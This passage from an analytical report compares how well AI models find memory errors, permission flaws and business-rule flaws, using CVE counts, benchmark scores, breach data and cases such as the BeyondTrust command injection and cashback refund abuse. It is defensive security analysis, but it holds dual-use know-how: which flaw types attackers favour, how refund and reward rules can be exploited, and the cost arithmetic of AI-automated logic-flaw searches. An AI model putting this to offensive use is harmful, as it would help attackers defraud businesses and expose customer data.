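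Cashback on payment cards is a more difficult example. Suppose a customer earns €10 by spending €500 on a card that pays 2% back. If the customer later returns €200 worth of goods, the card company should take back €4. Rashid and Rath (2026), in *Refunded but Rewarded*, tested this on six cards from US companies. One company never took anything back. Two others took rewards back in some cases, but timing gaps let customers cash in the reward before the correction. The remaining three recovered the full amount, if necessary by letting the customer's reward balance go below zero.

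The rule is split among the shop, which decides how long customers have to return goods, the card company, which decides when to pay rewards, and the reward programme's terms, which define who is entitled to what, so no single program contains all of it. Each purchase and refund can be valid by itself. Testing also requires real purchases, sometimes weeks of waiting, and card accounts that require proof of identity, which is why Rashid and Rath used only accounts they already held. An agent with 20 minutes and a copy of the card company's code could not repeat their experiment, though it might notice that the refund code never changes the reward balance.

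Much of the difficulty disappears once somebody has stated the rule. Rashid and Rath express it as a condition that a program can check: a customer's rewards must never exceed what their spending after refunds entitles them to. Like the profit test for smart contracts, this condition would work for many reward programmes, although each has its own rates and limits.

Refund policy can be harder still, because the software may be doing what its owners asked. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) describes shopping platforms that automatically approve refund requests that meet conditions such as a price threshold or certain keywords. Suppose an agent finds that a shop refunds every claim under €10 without asking for evidence. This could be a mistake, or the owners may have decided that checking small claims costs more than paying them. The answer depends on the shop's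 labour costs and its losses to fraud.

Whether a business rule is sound can also change while the code stays the same. A shop's policy of accepting a photograph as proof of damaged goods made sense when faking one took some effort. Image generators have made it easy, so the same policy may now lose the shop a lot of money. Limits on transfers or failed payments raise the same problem, because a tester can check whether a bank enforces its limit of €1,000 a day but not whether that limit is low enough.

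Rashid and Rath connect the cashback flaws to MITRE's catalogue entry for programs that fail to enforce a workflow, and to OWASP's 2025 list of ten kinds of business-logic abuse. Standard lists like these can prompt an agent to try skipping or repeating a step, but they don't specify which steps a particular company requires.

Benchmarks barely cover these rules. AnonVul draws on public security advisories for open-source projects, and Yang, Xu and colleagues dropped 15 candidates because there was too little public evidence. A flaw in a bank's refund policy will rarely appear in such records. Rashid and Rath, for example, reported the worst cashback flaw through a private programme and do not name the company.

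*Benchmarking AI Pentesting Tools*, from the security company Escape, includes a deliberately faulty online shop where customers can order negative quantities and misuse coupons. Both flaws break business rules, but hardly any shop would want to accept negative quantities, so a model can guess that rule without knowing anything about the owners.

A more demanding benchmark would give agents the company's written policies along with the application. *AgenTest* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing AI agents that carry out business tasks, such as changing customers' orders, rather than applications. It extracts explicit rules, sets up situations where each rule applies, and checks the agent's messages and actions as well as the resulting data. About 60% of the runs that broke a rule left no sign of it in the final data. For example, if a company requires an identity check before a refund,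 a refund of the correct amount looks the same in the accounts whether or not anyone made the check.

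## Whether counts and scores can be compared across classes

Public lists of flaws found by AI contain far more memory errors than missing permission checks. This difference would show that models are better at finding memory errors only if people had searched equally hard for both kinds of flaw and both kinds were equally likely to be listed.

### What the public records contain

The figures that best support the claim come from the security company Securin. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) compares 186 CVEs credited to AI with all 40,323 CVEs from 2026 so far, and with the 1,654 of those that have a published exploit. The comparison counts weakness labels, and one CVE can have several. The article's summary and main text give slightly different figures, so the table shows both.

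| Share of weakness labels | CVEs credited to AI | CVEs with a public exploit | All 2026 CVEs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Memory corruption | 50.1% or 57.7% | 9.8% or 9.5% | 18.4% or 19.0% |
| Injection | 4.2% or 3.8% | 31.0% or 24.3% | 23.0% or 20.1% |

Verma argues that AI is doing more than speeding up what human researchers already do, because its discoveries don't resemble the wider population of CVEs. But the mix of flaws would also differ if people mostly used AI on software with many memory errors.

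The sample is also small, and Verma describes the 186 CVEs only as "publicly attributed", without explaining which credits qualified. CyberScoop reported that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 1,061 AI-assisted discoveries in the first half of 2026, nearly six times Securin's total. Nobody knows whether the discoveries outside Securin's sample have the same mix of flaws.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concludes that AI is changing the types of flaws people find. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports Google's finding that 50% of the flaws it considered likely AI discoveries allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of other CVEs. Remote code execution lets an attacker run their own code on someone else's computer over a network.

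Remote code execution is a consequence of a flaw, not a kind of flaw. Memory errors often allow it, but so does command injection. One of Google's examples is a command injection flaw that an AI system found in BeyondTrust's remote-support software without human help. The 50% figure therefore doesn't show that AI found mostly memory errors.

Google also rated 58% of the likely AI discoveries as medium risk, compared with 28% of the others. It thinks the difference is largely because researchers point their agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning broadly. People who search important software will find more important flaws, regardless of how good their tools are.

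### How equal skill can produce a lopsided list

Anyone can download an open-source C library, build it and run an agent on it, but an outsider needs permission, and usually an account, to test a bank's portal. Researchers also choose which flaws to look for, as Anthropic's researchers did when they concentrated on memory errors.

A flaw in a hosted service also rarely gets a CVE. CVEs help people work out which of their installed programs need an update. When a bank repairs its own portal, its customers have nothing to install, so the bank has little reason to publish a record. The flaws that Thacker and JD's agent found in live services probably received few CVEs.

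Even when a CVE exists, it rarely shows whether AI was involved. Lbath and colleagues found that only 43% of 2026 records name any finder, and that 2.4% to 2.8% of records in each quarter had a known AI finder. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reports a 563% rise in Chrome's CVEs over the year before, but Garrity found no firm confirmation of which tools caused it. Credit can also be a matter of opinion. A researcher who found a serious flaw in ActiveMQ, a message-passing server, described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human".

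These effects can add up to a large difference. In the following example, with invented numbers, a model finds exactly half of the flaws of each kind in the code it searches:

| Invented numbers | Memory errors in open-source C | Missing permission checks in hosted services |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flaws that exist | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flaws in code that somebody searches with AI | 600 | 200 |
| Flaws the model finds (50%) | 300 | 100 |
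| Findings that get a CVE (80% and 10%) | 240 | 10 |
| CVEs that credit AI (20%) | 48 | 2 |

Memory errors make up 96% of the final list, although the model is equally good at both.

The share of flaws that are memory errors depends on which software is counted. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied 13 large US companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Before the project's launch, memory errors made up 33% of the flaws in these companies' products, compared with 15.5% for other companies outside China. The Glasswing companies make operating systems, browsers and network software, largely in languages like C. About a third of the other group's CVEs came from three organisations that specialise in WordPress plugins and small web applications, where most flaws are injection flaws.

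An AI search of the Glasswing companies' products could therefore produce a list with about 33% memory errors even if the model were equally good at finding every kind of flaw. That is well above the 18% or 19% for all CVEs, but below Securin's 50% or 58%. The remaining gap could come from deliberate searches for memory errors, from incomplete credits, or from models being better at finding memory errors.

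Another set of records leans towards application flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) covers GitHub security advisories whose fixes credit an AI coding agent. Server-side request forgery accounted for 11.1% of these advisories, compared with 5.4% of a reference group, and missing authorization for 6.2%, compared with 5.4%. These figures concern who helped to fix the flaws, not who found them, and the paper suggests that the difference may reflect which projects adopted coding agents early. Lists of AI discoveries that lean towards memory errors may likewise reflect which projects adopted AI early.

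### The same companies before and after

Comparing the same companies before and after they received a stronger model avoids part of this problem, because their products stay roughly the same. Mosk compared the flaws published from October 2025 to September 2026 for the 13 Glasswing companies and for 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic bars from using its models. The table shows how much more the number of published flaws rose for the Glasswing companies than for the Chinese ones. The percentages are calculated from Mosk's estimates.

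| Type of flaw | Monthly average per Glasswing company before launch | Rise relative to Chinese companies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Memory-safety flaws | 8.4 | 90% |
| All other flaws | 20.0 | 115% |
| Flaws that an automatic test can confirm | 12.9 | 128% |
| "Complex weaknesses" | 15.5 | 105% |

Mosk's "complex weaknesses", which include missing authorization checks and broken authentication, rose about as much as memory errors did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI helps mainly with memory errors. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real difference between the types, since the 95% confidence interval for memory errors runs from roughly 20% to almost 200%.

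The complex group also contains race conditions and weak cryptography, so it is much broader than permission checks and business rules. The companies' own security teams accounted for only about a third of the rise. Most of the rest came from outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos but could use public models.

A percentage rise also depends on how many flaws people were finding before, so equal rises in two classes don't mean equal recall. Suppose people used to find 10 memory errors and 10 missing permission checks a month, and the model now finds 20 of each. If there were 20 memory errors and 200 missing permission checks to find, the model finds all of the memory errors but only a tenth of the missing checks.

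### Why benchmark scores do not line up

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because their makers know which flaws the code contains. But the makers also decide how much help the agent gets, and that can affect scores more than the kind of flaw does.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent is equally good with memory errors and permission checks. It examines the right code 50% of the time, recognises the flaw there 80% of the time, and can then demonstrate it 80% of the time. Its score when it starts with nothing but the software is:

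0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%

If a benchmark describes the flaw in advance, the same agent only has to complete the last step, and it scores 80%. If the benchmark gives no description but allows three independent attempts, the agent scores 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%. With one attempt each, the agent would score 48 points higher on a memory-error benchmark with descriptions than on a permission-check benchmark without them, and the descriptions would account for the whole gap.

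Published scores come from tests that give agents different amounts of information. The best models score about 85% on CyberGym, which describes each memory error to the agent. AnonVul gives no description of its business-logic flaws, and the best score there is 23%. CyberGym's top scores also come from stronger models than any in AnonVul's main test.

Choosing a different benchmark reverses the result. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that, given only the project's code, reported 44 of 46 known flaws (96%) from BountyBench. BountyBench consists mostly of web flaws, so comparing this score with CyberGym's would suggest that web flaws are easier. That comparison would be no fairer, because *Antiproof* counts a report that matches the known flaw, while CyberGym requires an input that causes a crash.

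The two most comparable existing tests are probably CyberGym-E2E (the version without descriptions) and the part of AnonVul in which agents can read the source code. Both use real flaws without describing the target, and both tested GPT-5.4.

| | CyberGym-E2E | AnonVul with source code |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt asks for | Memory errors | Logic flaws |
| Limits per attempt | 90 minutes and $10 | 20 minutes and $5 |
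| Product name | Visible | Removed |
| GPT-5.4, any flaw | 67.9% | Not counted |
| GPT-5.4, the target flaw | 22.2% | 25.0% |

The difference in scores between the two benchmarks depends almost entirely on what counts as success. CyberGym-E2E's headline result counts any memory error, while AnonVul counts only the target flaw. When only the target flaw counts, GPT-5.4 did about equally well on both.

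Each of these two scores is probably too low, for different reasons, so they don't show that the model is equally good at both kinds of flaw. In CyberGym-E2E, the agent could stop after finding a flaw other than the target, and it had to repair the target as well as find it. In AnonVul, the agent had less time and money and wasn't given the product's name, which Yang, Xu and colleagues found helps considerably. A shared benchmark would have to keep all of these conditions the same for both kinds of flaw.

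### One protocol for every kind of flaw

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing this. It is a benchmark from AISLE, which sells AI vulnerability scanners, and it tested ten models on 95 CVEs that AISLE's own system had discovered. The CVEs come from eight open-source projects and include memory errors, injection flaws, faulty permission checks and mistakes in checking certificates.

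Every model ran in the same simple scanner, which received between one and seven source files, including the faulty one, but no description of the flaw. The scanner could search the rest of the project for particular words, but it did not run the program. A second model then compared each report with the known flaw and gave credit only if the report identified the same code, cause, attack condition and effect. Each model had four attempts.

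| Main language of the project | Flaws | Median recall of the ten models | Best model | Missed by every model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

This is the opposite of what the popular claim predicts. The JavaScript and PHP projects are web applications, and the C projects are OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server.

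The benchmark also partly separates a flaw's location from its type, because its 37 authorization and authentication flaws occur in all three languages. On average, 8.1 of the ten models found each of these flaws in JavaScript, 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C. In a statistical model of the results, language explained more than twice as much of the variation as flaw type did. Flaws in longer files were also harder to find, even among the C projects.

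Simecek and colleagues speculate that in the web applications, the files the model receives usually include the code that decides whom to trust. In the C projects, they suggest, a flaw may depend on state built up by many earlier function calls, so the evidence may be outside those files. This explanation is consistent with the difficulty that models had with smart contracts split across several addresses.

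However, HoF-Bench removes two important differences between the kinds of flaw. It gives models the right files, so they don't have to search a whole application for a missing permission check. Its scanner can't run the program, so models can't use a crash to confirm a memory error. The results therefore show how well models read code, which is only part of what an agent does in practice.

The C flaws may also be harder to find because people have already removed the easy ones. OpenSSL and curl are among the most heavily tested programs, so a flaw that survived there until 2026 is likely to be subtle. The JavaScript flaws seem to come from a single project, the task-board software WeKan, which has probably had much less scrutiny. Language, project and past testing vary together, and 95 flaws are too few to separate their effects.

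All ten models were small or inexpensive, and stronger models might do better on C in particular. AISLE chose the flaws from its own discoveries, so the test leaves out any that its system could not find. Nobody checked the judging model's decisions by hand. The study measured only recall, so it does not show which kind of flaw produces more false reports.

HoF-Bench is still the best direct comparison available, because it holds the models, the scanner, the number of attempts and the scoring constant. Cost may be one reason such studies are rare. *ChainVul* (2026), another benchmark, tests four models overall but analyses only GPT-5.5 by type of flaw, partly because including all four would have quadrupled the cost.

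A better test would give a leading model the tools to run the software and match memory errors with permission flaws from projects of similar size and testing history. The model would have to search whole projects for both kinds of flaw.

### What one scan leaves behind

A count from a single scan is even less reliable for estimating how many flaws of each kind remain. In HoF-Bench, one scan found an average of 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four scans. Twelve scans divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four scans by the best single model found 65 for $128.

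Echo's November study found less agreement between models. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 used the same software to search two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. Only one of the 121 issues appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two, and the other 100 appeared in just one. Mitchell reports that Mythos had the most confirmed findings overall but did not lead on every project.

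These counts allow a rough estimate of how many flaws all three models missed. Suppose there are N flaws, and each model independently has the same chance p of finding each one. The expected numbers of flaws found by exactly one model and by exactly two models are then:

3Np(1 − p)² = 100

3Np²(1 − p) = 20

Dividing the second equation by the first gives p/(1 − p) = 0.2, so p is 1/6 and N is 288. The three models together would have missed 167 flaws, more than they found. The same assumptions predict that 1.3 flaws would be found by all three models, close to the actual count of one.

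The estimate could easily be wrong. Some of the 121 issues may not be real, and the same flaw may appear twice under different descriptions. Either problem would make the estimate too high. Models also differ in what they classify as a flaw. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour. Groß's comparison of BigSleep and Fuzzilli also gives reason for caution, because simply matching their reports understated the overlap.

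Echo does not divide its findings by type, but the same reasoning shows why comparing types requires more than one scan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two scans of a router's software each find 20 memory errors, 16 of them the same. The second scan found 80% of the first scan's errors, so a scan seems to catch about 80% of the memory errors. That would put the total at about 25, of which the two scans together found 24.

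Now suppose the same two scans each find five missing permission checks in the router's admin panel, with only one in common. Each scan then seems to catch about 20% of them, so the total is again about 25. Together, the two scans found nine. Someone who saw only the first scan's results, 20 memory errors and five missing permission checks, might reasonably think the admin panel was the safer part.

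Agreement between scans can be misleading too. In Semgrep's audit of its hardest codebase, all five models failed to find 19 of the 27 missing permission checks, even though the overlap between their findings would suggest that few were left. If models miss the same flaws, running more of them will not reveal how many remain, and somebody has to examine the code in another way.

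## Which flaws cause damage in practice

One argument holds that if AI models mainly find memory errors, the harm from AI would be limited. Many losses come from stolen passwords, missing permission checks and abused workflows, so most of what attackers do today would stay the same. The opposing argument is that memory errors are more dangerous, because one flaw in a browser or operating system can expose millions of machines, while a faulty discount rule exposes one shop.

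Defenders use the same models as attackers, a fact missing from both arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses €1 million a year to attacks, half through memory errors and half through missing permission checks. If only defenders use AI, and it removes 60% of the losses from memory errors but 10% of those from missing checks, the total falls to €650,000 (€200,000 from memory errors and €450,000 from missing checks). If only attackers use AI, and it doubles the losses from memory errors but adds 10% to those from missing checks, the total rises to €1.55 million. The models are better at finding memory errors than missing checks in both cases, yet losses fall in one and rise in the other. The result therefore depends on who uses the models first and how quickly repairs reach the people at risk.

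### How attackers get in

The argument that a gap limits damage relies on attackers mostly getting in by other means. That has become less true. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Leaving aside breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders abusing their access, the most common first steps were:

| First step | Share of breaches |
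|---|---:|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% |
| Using stolen credentials | 13% |
| Pretexting, such as posing as a colleague on the phone | 6% |

Exploitation was at 20% a year earlier, when stolen credentials led the list at 22%. The share for credentials has fallen partly because Verizon now counts pretexting separately. Without that change, it would have been 16%. Exploitation's share also varies by industry, from 38% in manufacturing to 20% in healthcare, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026).

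Attackers used stolen credentials at some point in 39% of breaches. A stolen password isn't a flaw in the code, but it can make such a flaw more damaging. A thief with one customer's password can read that customer's invoices, and can also read every other customer's if the site doesn't check who owns each invoice.

AI can also help attackers who don't look for flaws. Verizon studied 793 users whom Anthropic had caught using its models maliciously. Of the techniques they sought help with for getting into systems, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. But phishing's share of actual breaches barely changed, so the help may not have made phishing attacks more successful.

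Verizon's data provide little information about broken business rules. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if somebody obtains data they shouldn't have, so a customer who collects the same refund twice isn't included. The data also end before models began finding flaws in very large numbers in 2026.

### Exploited flaws by kind

Broken access control ranks first in OWASP's (2025) list of web application risks, which is based on tests of more than 2.8 million applications. On average, 3.73% of the applications had at least one such weakness. Injection ranked fifth, and insecure design, which is closer to business logic, ranked sixth. OWASP acknowledges that its data mostly cover what automated tools can test for. These tools fail to detect most missing permission checks, so 3.73% is probably far too low.

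OWASP's list shows which flaws applications contain, not which ones attackers use. The best-known record of exploited flaws is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The counts below come from two MITRE lists, *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025) and *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The counts cover CVEs from June 2024 to June 2025, according to MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2025).

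| Weakness | Flaws in the US exploited catalogue |
|---|---:|
| Command injection | 20 |
| Use after free | 14 |
| Writing outside the permitted memory | 12 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 11 |
| Script injection | 7 |
| Database injection | 4 |
| Missing authorization | 0 |

These rows cover only part of the catalogue and contain 31 injection flaws and 26 memory errors. The security company Cyble counted the flaws CISA added in 2025 and found similar numbers of memory errors, with 11 use-after-free flaws and 10 out-of-bounds writes.

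The last row is the most surprising, because MITRE ranks missing authorization as the fourth most dangerous weakness overall. A program with missing authentication doesn't check who you are, so anyone on the internet can use the function. Missing authorization means that the program doesn't check what you're allowed to do, and an attacker often needs an account first. Attackers who want to break into thousands of systems at once usually prefer a flaw that needs no account. The security company Rapid7 found that 62% of the flaws exploited in the second quarter of 2026 needed no action by a user, up from 53% a year earlier.

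Attackers may be exploiting missing authorization even though the count is zero. A flaw needs a CVE to enter the catalogue, and flaws in a company's own portal rarely get one. Someone also has to notice the attack, which is difficult when each request looks like normal use. Analysts may also file some of these flaws under another label, such as incorrect authorization.

Verizon's figures by kind of flaw count flaws that organisations had to repair, most of which probably caused no breach. These figures are more even, with scanners finding at least one catalogued memory-safety flaw in 89% of about 12,200 organisations and at least one access-control flaw in 85%. Nearly every organisation runs an operating system and a browser, and so will have memory errors to patch. The access-control group is also much broader than missing authorization.

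The security company VulnCheck keeps a larger list of exploited flaws than CISA. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 495 flaws added in the first half of the year. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of these against vulnerable computers it runs as decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) lists the most common targets as website content management systems (163 flaws), devices at the edge of a network (68), operating systems (44) and server software (40).

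Many of the 163 are in plugins for WordPress, a tool for building websites. A plugin is application code, but thousands of sites may run the same one. Attackers therefore exploit flaws in application code on a large scale when many organisations share that code.

Bug-bounty programmes cover the hosted services that these lists leave out, but their payments are a poor measure of damage. The $20,000 that Google paid for a V8 flaw is within the range of rewards for BountyBench's mostly web-based flaws, so these figures don't show that either kind of flaw is worth more. A reward also reflects what an organisation will pay for a report rather than what a criminal could earn from the flaw.

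### Reach, value and repair

WannaCry is the standard example of the widespread damage a memory error can cause. In May 2017, the program spread through such an error in Windows file sharing, locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

A missing permission check usually exposes one company, but that company may hold data about many people. In 2019, the US title insurer First American turned out to have exposed more than 800 million document images, some showing Social Security numbers. Anyone with a link to one document could change a number in the address and see another, the same error as on the accounting site with the invoices. The company's own security staff had found the flaw months earlier, but it had not been fixed.

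Business-rule flaws can be costly too, as the theft of more than $120 million from Balancer through a rounding error showed.

| Kind of flaw | Who is exposed | What an attacker gains | Signs of an attack | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error | Usually everyone who runs the product | Often control of the computer | Sometimes crashes | The vendor, then every user |
| Injection | Users of a product, or one site | Data or control of a server | Commands inside ordinary input | The vendor and its users, or the site's owner |
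| Missing permission check | Usually the customers of one service | Other people's data or powers | Normal requests, perhaps in unusual numbers | The service's owner |
| Broken business rule | Usually one company | Money, goods or services | Losses in the accounts | The owner, who may first have to settle the rule |

A flaw's reach depends mainly on how many people run the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to attack many systems at once through a logic flaw in a popular web-based tool for administering computers. The developer had written an exception into the code that let anyone with a valid password skip the second step of two-factor login. Google told the vendor and may have stopped the attack before it began. The case combines a stolen password, a logic flaw and wide reach, which the two opposing arguments treat as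 separate.

Google is highly confident that the criminals used AI to help find and exploit this flaw, but CyberScoop reported that Google had not yet determined whether AI discovered it itself.

The kind of flaw seems to make little difference to how long developers take to fix their own code. In Verizon's data, developers typically needed six to seven months to fix half of the flaws in each of three groups: memory safety, access control and resource management. Faulty input checks took the longest, at just over 13 months. These figures come from companies with established testing processes, so other companies may be slower.

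Excessive permissions can also take a long time to correct, even when no code is faulty. Verizon found that suppliers took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak-password and permission problems in their cloud accounts, but only about a month to resolve half of the problems with multi-factor login. Verizon suggests this is because almost everyone agrees that multi-factor login should be on, while somebody has to decide which permissions each account needs.

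### How often attackers use flaws that AI found

VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws discovered with AI assistance and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The exploited products included Windows, the Linux kernel, the file server ProFTPD and the publishing system Ghost, so attackers did not target only low-level code. VulnCheck does not break down the 14 by kind of flaw.

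VulnCheck compares the 1.3% with an overall rate of 1.4%, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The overall rate divides all flaws newly known to be exploited, including old ones, by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. Attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, or about 0.6% of the roughly 35,000 new CVEs that the overall rate implies. AI-found flaws could therefore have a higher rate than other flaws of the same age, but they could also have a lower one if the 1,061 have been public for much longer than 31 days.

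The rate will probably rise for the flaws already counted. Of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, half took more than 80 days to go from publication to the first evidence of an attack. In June, many AI discoveries had been public for less time than that.

More flaws had been found by then, but quick attacks had not risen to match. The number of CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number exploited within 31 days stayed close to 200, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers have limited time, and a new flaw helps them only if it is better than the ones they already have.

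Mascellino reports later figures from Google, in which the average number of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026 up to August. Zero-days, which Google Threat Intelligence Group defines as flaws that attackers used before a public patch existed, rose from eight to 11 a month. By subtraction, exploited flaws that already had a patch rose from about 2.5 to seven a month. Google suggests that AI may be helping attackers turn patches and published demonstrations into working attacks. If so, attackers can benefit from AI without finding new flaws.

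Google's totals can't be compared with VulnCheck's because Google counts far fewer exploited flaws. VulnCheck added 495, or more than 80 a month. Google regards the confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early sign, not an established trend.

### The BeyondTrust flaw

The clearest example of such an attack involves the command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, which let an attacker run commands on the server without logging in. An autonomous tool from the company Hacktron found the flaw on 31 January 2026, according to Intel 471's *CVE-2026-1731* (2026). The tool used variant analysis, the search for new flaws that resemble known ones.

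On 2 February, two days after the discovery, BeyondTrust patched the systems it hosts for customers. Customers who ran the software on their own servers had to install the patch themselves unless they had automatic updates enabled. Rapid7 reports that Hacktron had found about 8,500 such servers that were exposed to the internet and potentially vulnerable.

One group of attackers used the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within seven days. *BeyondTrust OS Command Injection Vulnerability*, an advisory from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), confirms the attacks and adds that somebody had published a demonstration.

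The AI discovery protected the hosted customers almost immediately. Everyone else had to install the repair before attackers could use the disclosure to find and exploit the flaw, so the outcome depended heavily on who installed the repair. Nobody knows whether attackers would have found the flaw without the disclosure, so the case doesn't show that AI caused the damage. The flaw was not a memory error, and Rapid7 describes exploiting it as straightforward.

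### The backlog of repairs

When many organisations share the same code, the vendor can fix a flaw once for everyone. That gives defenders a large advantage, but only if the vendor keeps up with the flaws being found and users install the updates.

Vendors are already behind on fixes. In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing. By the end of June, VulnCheck had traced 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had used one (about 0.8%). The rate for all 23,019 is unknown because most were still private. VulnCheck also criticises Anthropic's public ledger for not growing beyond its original 1,611 entries, even though more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadlines. By November, Garrity counted 217 fixed flaws, still a small share.

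An unpublished flaw is fairly safe while only the finder and the maintainer know about it. But attackers can use models too, and two searches of the same code sometimes find the same flaws.

Users are also slow to repair flaws. Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the catalogued flaws in their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. The main cause seems to be volume, since the median organisation had 16 catalogued flaws to deal with, up from 11. After four weeks, 35% of individual cases, or about 184 million copies of these flaws, were still unrepaired. Even good organisations rarely fixed more than 40% in the first week.

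Finding more flaws could make this worse for a while. If a model doubles the number of flaws a vendor repairs, users have twice as many repairs to install, and attackers can study each repair to learn what was wrong with the old version. Hosted services largely avoid the problem, as BeyondTrust's did, because the vendor installs the repair itself.

### The owner's advantage in private applications

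Only the company can repair its own portal, so there is no shared patch. But an outside attacker usually doesn't have the source code or know the company's rules. Having the code and knowing the rules both make it considerably easier for a model to find flaws, as the results on AnonVul and on the logic flaws in SQLite showed.

*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), written for Google's security consultancy Mandiant, advises companies to use this advantage by concentrating AI audits on code they can read, including services that handle logins and systems that receive data from the internet.

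The owner's advantage is sometimes smaller than it looks. Anyone can read the source code of an open-source shop or WordPress plugin. A customer can learn many of the rules by using a service normally, and a former employee may know the rest. The owner also has to look for flaws and act on what they find. First American's managers did not act in time.

| Code | What an outside attacker has | What the defender has | Main obstacle for the defender |
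|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and open source | The code and often the rules | The same, plus contact with the maintainers | Getting every user to update |
| Shared but closed source | The finished program, but not its source | The vendor has the source | Getting every user to update |
| Private application | Usually only a customer account | The source and people who know the rules | Finding staff to search and repair |

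If models are weak at inferring rules, outside attackers gain little from using them on private applications, while owners can make up for the weakness by writing the rules down. In shared code, however, most memory errors break rules that everyone already knows, so the owner's knowledge gives much less of an advantage.

### Where people still need to check

Czarniak expects people to remain necessary wherever a flaw depends on what the business wants. Connecting a model to internal documents helps, but those documents are often out of date or contradict each other, so the model may rely on a diagram of a system that no longer exists. He also distinguishes finding a badly configured service from asking why that service can read the whole database. A model may find the bad configuration without anyone having asked it why the service has that access.

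His method for controlling false reports is to make the agent write a test that demonstrates each flaw, run the test automatically, and discard the report if the test fails. This works well for memory errors. For missing permission checks, it could discard real flaws because the agent failed to set up the two accounts the test needs. A company that adopts the method should therefore have someone check a sample of the discarded reports, at least for code that handles permissions or money.

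A successful test doesn't settle how urgent the flaw is. Czarniak gives a sample formula for ranking flaws from 0 to 100:

Risk = 0.2 × severity + 0.4 × exposure of the system + 0.4 × threat

Suppose a memory error has a standard severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which the formula converts to 98. The error is in an internal tool with no sensitive data, so its exposure is 25, and an attack would be theoretical and complex, so its threat is also 25. A missing permission check has a severity of 6.5, or 65, but it is in a public portal that holds customer data, so its exposure is 100. A working demonstration of an attack exists, so its threat is 75.

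Memory error: 0.2 × 98 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 25 = 39.6

Missing permission check: 0.2 × 65 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 75 = 83

Czarniak intends the formula for published flaws in software that companies buy, and each company chooses its own weights. But its arithmetic also explains why a defender should not rank flaws by technical severity alone or assume that memory errors always come first.

For shared software, most companies need people to decide which updates to install first and to check that those updates don't break anything. They don't need their own experts to search Chrome for memory errors. For private applications, they need someone who can specify the rules, such as who may see which records, which actions customers may repeat and who may approve a payment. An AI agent can then search for violations, and a person can examine the cases where a rule is unclear.

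### If models get better at inferring rules

Google says that leading models are good at finding flaws like the two-factor login one because they can compare what the developer meant to enforce with an exception that contradicts it. It adds that the models still struggle with complicated permission systems in large companies.

Attackers are also trying to make AI models better at finding logic flaws. Google has seen some of them experiment with an add-on for Claude Code that contains lessons from more than 85,000 real flaws, which the Chinese bug-bounty platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. Google does not report how well the add-on works.

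Better inference would weaken the argument that flaws specific to one company do little harm. The cost of finding these flaws has partly protected businesses, since an attacker has to study each company separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker looks at 1,000 small shops and that 5% have a rule that can be abused for $3,000. The possible gain is 50 × $3,000 = $150,000. If an expert's time costs $2,000 per shop, the search costs $2 million and isn't worth doing. If an agent can do the same work for $50 per shop, the search costs $50,000 and leaves a profit of $100,000.

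The owners could run the same search first, probably with better results because they have the source code and can supply their policies. If a rule exists only in a contract or in someone's head, they would keep that advantage no matter how good models became at reading code. Open-source plugins would be in a worse position because attackers can read the code and infer the rules as easily as the maintainers can, and thousands of sites would then have to install each fix.
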